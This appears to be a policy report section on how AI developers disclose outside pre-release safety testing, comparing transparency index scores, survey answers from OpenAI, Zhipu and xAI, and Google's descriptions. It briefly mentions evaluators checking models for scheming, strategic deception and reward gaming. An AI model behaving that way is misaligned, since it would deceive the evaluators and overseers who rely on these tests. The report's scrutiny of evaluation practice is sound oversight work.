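As the first column shows, a developer that has signed the code must already write down how much access its evaluators had and what their findings contributed to the decision. This weakens a common objection to fuller disclosure, that it would take too much work just before a launch. The developer would need to remove secrets and dangerous detail before publishing those passages, but it could still disclose, for example, that evaluators had 12 business days and no access to a version of the model without refusals.

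## What developers publish in practice

Most of what the public knows about outside evaluations is what developers choose to disclose, because they have to publish so little. Several groups have tried to measure developers' practices in different ways. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the promises companies make in their safety policies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, sent companies a survey. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored what companies had disclosed about their main models. A company can do well on one measure and badly on another, because a promise to use outside testers doesn't prove that anyone tested a model, and a test may never appear in a published report.

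### Promises in safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's policy for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that matched the highest score on every criterion would get 54%, so most developers could do much better by copying what others already promise.

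Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions. This wording leaves California little to enforce when it holds developers to their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions of their frameworks without clear justification.

Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. These scores measure internal oversight, not third-party evaluation, but an outside finding is more likely to be taken seriously if it reaches someone who isn't also responsible for the launch date.

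Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's written commitments may not reflect what it does. A developer could arrange excellent outside testing despite having a vague framework, or could ignore a precise one.

### The transparency index

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Two members of the team scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. OpenAI, Google, Meta and four other companies submitted reports on their own practices. The team compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. The scores are for each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5. Newer models have since replaced these.

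The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave companies an average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall is probably due to changes in the index, since only nine indicators stayed the same and several others became stricter. But Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish.

Two of the indicators cover outside evaluation. One gives companies a point for disclosing the parties they contract to evaluate risks. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned it, while Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba were among those that didn't. A company can earn the point without naming those parties. The scoring notes in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the index team's file on the company, call for statistics about them, and the model answer gives only the numbers of nonprofits, contractors and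 researchers. The scorers gave OpenAI the point for disclosing "two contracted parties", apparently the American and British government institutes. Those institutes work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, so they don't fit the category well.

The indicator on evaluation before release is much more demanding. A company must name its outside evaluators and disclose the terms (such as who controls the results) and any payment. OpenAI named five evaluators of o3: METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the two government institutes. It scored zero because it had not disclosed the terms or any payments.

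None of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI earned the point for evaluation before release. Wan and colleagues don't list who did, but their other figures imply that it was only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses. The 13 companies earned 21 points in total on the five indicators about risk. Nine were for listing the risks considered, four for publishing risk results at release, one for making those results reproducible and five for disclosing contracted parties, which leaves two for evaluation before release. IBM earned one of these, because it scored on all five indicators, and Writer's total makes sense only if it earned the other.

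Even those two points don't prove that an outsider tested anything, because a company can also earn the point by disclosing that nobody did. The rule is sensible for a transparency index, but it means a good score is not evidence of good testing.

### What three companies told the Future of Life Institute

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), an expert panel graded seven companies, and the Institute sent out a survey with six questions on outside testing before release. The published answers come from Zhipu AI (a Chinese developer), xAI and OpenAI, and nobody audited them.

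The Future of Life Institute asked each company whether it had commissioned independent organisations to test its model for dangerous capabilities or tendencies. xAI answered clearly that it had not.

Asked whether outsiders had already tested its model, Zhipu answered yes but declined to name them, saying "We intend to share our model with certain independent organizations". Because that statement is about the future, the yes may refer to planned tests. Zhipu also reported that outsiders had more than three weeks with the model, with safety filters disabled and no limit on queries. These are good terms, but readers can't check them with the testers because Zhipu didn't name them.

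OpenAI named the same five evaluators as in its system card and gave more detail about what they tested. METR measured how well the model acts autonomously and whether it games its rewards. Pattern Labs tested three hacking skills, including simulated attacks on a network, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and strategic deception. OpenAI wrote that it had sometimes paid private consultants. The survey defined an independent organisation as one with no financial ties to the company, so on a strict reading any paid consultants wouldn't count as independent.

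The longest continuous access any evaluator had to OpenAI's model lasted more than two weeks and at most three, less than the 20 business days that the EU code treats as a sign of adequate time. The Institute asked only for the longest period and the highest level of access, which makes developers look better. A company that gave one evaluator a month and four others an afternoon would report the same longest period as one that gave all five a month.

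In its survey response, OpenAI said that evaluators could publish freely about the released model if they tested it independently. Results from testing before release fell under a nondisclosure agreement or needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI also published agreed excerpts from evaluators' reports in its system cards, "with OpenAI having the final say for what content goes in System Cards". In some cases it wrote its own summary of the findings and showed it to the evaluator before release. A passage about METR in one of these cards is therefore best read as OpenAI's account, even if METR wrote most of the words.

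Zhipu selected four publication arrangements, ranging from publication without any approval to publication by the company, possibly with redactions. The terms may have varied by evaluator, but Zhipu didn't say which arrangement applied to which evaluator.

The Future of Life Institute also asked whether each company had released the same version of its model that went through its final round of safety evaluations. OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu all ticked yes. OpenAI added that it had tested an earlier checkpoint first, then used the final one to confirm the results of its automated tests. This is a reasonable procedure, but tests that needed human experts may have been done only on the earlier checkpoint, which a reader could not have known from the ticked box. xAI and Zhipu gave no explanation, so readers can't tell whether they also ran some tests only on an earlier version.

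The question was about safety evaluations in general, so a yes doesn't show that outside testers had access to the released version. xAI could answer yes even though it had commissioned no outside testing.

Five leading companies took part in the survey for the index's winter edition, according to the Institute's announcement of the results, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

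### The 2026 grades

The latest edition of the index came out in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded companies on 37 indicators, relying largely on published policies, research and disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

None of the nine companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) scored above a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, and failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic led in five of the six categories. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, which the index attributes partly to the company's "diverse engagement with external testing".

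OpenAI deserves credit for working with many outside testers. The grade combines this with the breadth of OpenAI's own evaluations, so it doesn't measure how well the company discloses the terms of outside testing.

### Assessors without names

Brundage and colleagues observe in their January 2026 paper on auditing that Google DeepMind frequently mentions third-party assessment but does not name the people or organisations involved. Outsiders usually can't tell whether these assessors are allowed to discuss their work, or how rigorous it was compared with better-documented evaluations. The lack of names also makes it hard for other companies to find and hire the same assessors.

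Google describes the external testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. Google says that "a small set of independent external groups" test early versions of a model through its External Safety Testing Program, and that domain experts and "a government body" test the model further after training. Google doesn't name the government body, although few governments have an institute that does this work.

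The scorers gave Google no point for its answer about special access to the model because Google had not disclosed how many outsiders received that access. A rough count, such as "about ten groups", would have been enough and seems unlikely to have revealed anything secret.

Google's answer dates from 2025, and Brundage and colleagues described only what the company typically does. Google could change this practice by listing the groups in its next model card.

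### Eight items in four disclosures

The table shows whether four of these disclosures include eight items a reader needs. The yes-or-no verdicts come from this report's reading of the companies' wording, not from Stanford or the Future of Life Institute. The OpenAI card column covers the general passage on third-party assessments of o3, which OpenAI cited to Stanford, but not the card's subsections on individual evaluators. The Google column covers the company's description of its testing programme. xAI has no column because it had no outside test to describe.

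| Item | OpenAI, o3 system card | OpenAI, survey answers | Google, on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Zhipu AI, survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator named | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Question stated | No, subjects only | No, subjects only | No | No |
| Version identified | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Safeguards stated | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deployment paths stated | No | No | No | No |
| Publication control stated | No | Yes | No | Yes |
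| Limitations stated | No | No | No | No |
| Effect on release stated | No | No | No | No |

Several of these verdicts were close. OpenAI wrote in the o3 card that evaluators received "early checkpoints, as well as the final launch candidate models". This counts as identifying the version because it shows that outsiders had a model close to the released one. But OpenAI gave no dates and did not match versions to results, so readers can't tell which findings came from early checkpoints. Google wrote only "early versions of the model", so readers can't tell whether outsiders had a model close to the released one.

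The o3 card names the subjects the UK institute covered, "cyber, chemical and biological, and autonomy capabilities", but not the specific questions it was asked to answer. An evaluator working on biology might be asked whether the model can help a beginner, whether it can speed up an expert, or whether it beats last year's model. A result that is reassuring on one of these questions could be alarming on another.

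The card also mentions that the UK institute tested "an early version of the safeguards". This doesn't establish whether the other safeguards were on or off when outsiders measured the model's capabilities, so the verdict is no. In the survey, OpenAI reported that outsiders had versions both with and without filters, including a helpful-only version. Google wrote that its testers "can turn off or down safety filters". This counts as a yes, although it doesn't show that the testers did so.

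Neither OpenAI nor Zhipu stated which products the results apply to. Both ticked survey options that mention an "inference API", but that term refers to how the testers accessed the model.

### Which items are usual and which are rare

When developers mention outside testing, the details they most often give are the evaluator's name and the broad subject of the tests, though Google has omitted even the name. OpenAI and Anthropic still name evaluators in their recent cards, including those for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A name is easy to publish, and a respected one makes the testing look more thorough.

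Developers report model versions and safeguards less regularly, and often too vaguely to show what was tested. All four disclosures in the table omit deployment paths, limitations and the evaluation's effect on the release. Disclosing any of these could make the evaluator's name less reassuring. For example, if a developer says that outsiders tested only one deployment path, readers will wonder about the others.

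OpenAI has shown that developers can publish details they rarely disclose. In its 2023 card for GPT-4, it disclosed that the outside testers never had the final version and that no reliable judgement was possible without testing it. In its card for gpt-oss, it explained why it had rejected three urgent recommendations. Neither disclosure seems to have harmed the company.

Publication control is the item most likely to appear outside the system card. For OpenAI, readers could find it in a survey answer or in METR's own reports. Details of lost time and refused access also tend to come from evaluators, or from journalists who speak to them, as with the day SecureBio lost on GPT-6 Astra. The evaluator's own report is a good first place to look for these details, though readers may be unable to find it if the developer hasn't named the evaluator.

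Evaluators also encounter problems that a developer may not think to report or may not know about. Brundage and colleagues describe providers that replaced a model with a weaker version when their servers were overloaded, without telling the evaluator, and mid-test updates that invalidated earlier results. A developer could state in good faith that an evaluator tested the final model when some of the answers came from a different version.

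### The reasons developers give

Google gave Stanford detailed reasons for withholding some information. It treats the cost of building Gemini 2.5 Pro as "highly confidential business information" that could expose its plans to competitors. It also argued that precise computing figures, combined with other facts, could reveal trade secrets or help an attacker reverse-engineer the model. These arguments are plausible for costs and computing, but they don't apply to the names of organisations that tested the model. Google gave no reason for leaving those names out when it described the testing programme.

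Zhipu wrote only that it preferred not to disclose its testers' identities. It could have a good reason, since a small evaluator with access to an unreleased model is an attractive target for hackers, and some evaluators may ask to remain anonymous. But the security concern mostly disappears once that access ends, and a developer whose evaluators want anonymity could say so.

In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said that limits on evaluators' queries can depend on what is technically feasible. It gave a similar reason for sometimes keeping records of evaluators' tests, which evaluators may dislike because their questions could leak. It also disclosed publication terms that its system card omitted, but its answers did not explain the omission. The terms are very unlikely to be too sensitive for a system card, since OpenAI disclosed them in the survey.

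Wan and colleagues suggest that companies report less about risks than about capabilities because admitting a risk could increase their liability if someone is harmed. Strong capability results, by contrast, help sell the product. This would explain why limitations and unfavourable findings are harder to find than benchmark scores, but it is an inference from the pattern of disclosure, and the companies haven't confirmed it.

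Some companies declined to take part in the transparency index. One said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency isn't appropriate for a company that sells to businesses. The results count against the second reason, since the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers.

Brundage and colleagues accept that developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some details from public documents, such as those that could help someone do harm. But they argue that the present gaps are "far from fully accounted for by these reasons". The evidence from OpenAI supports their argument, at least on publication terms.

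Asking developers directly seems to get them to disclose more. After the index team sent each company its provisional scores, the companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on about 19 indicators on average, and gained nearly ten points. Most of that information must already have existed inside the companies. But this only works if companies are willing to answer, and the number that submitted their own reports fell from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025.
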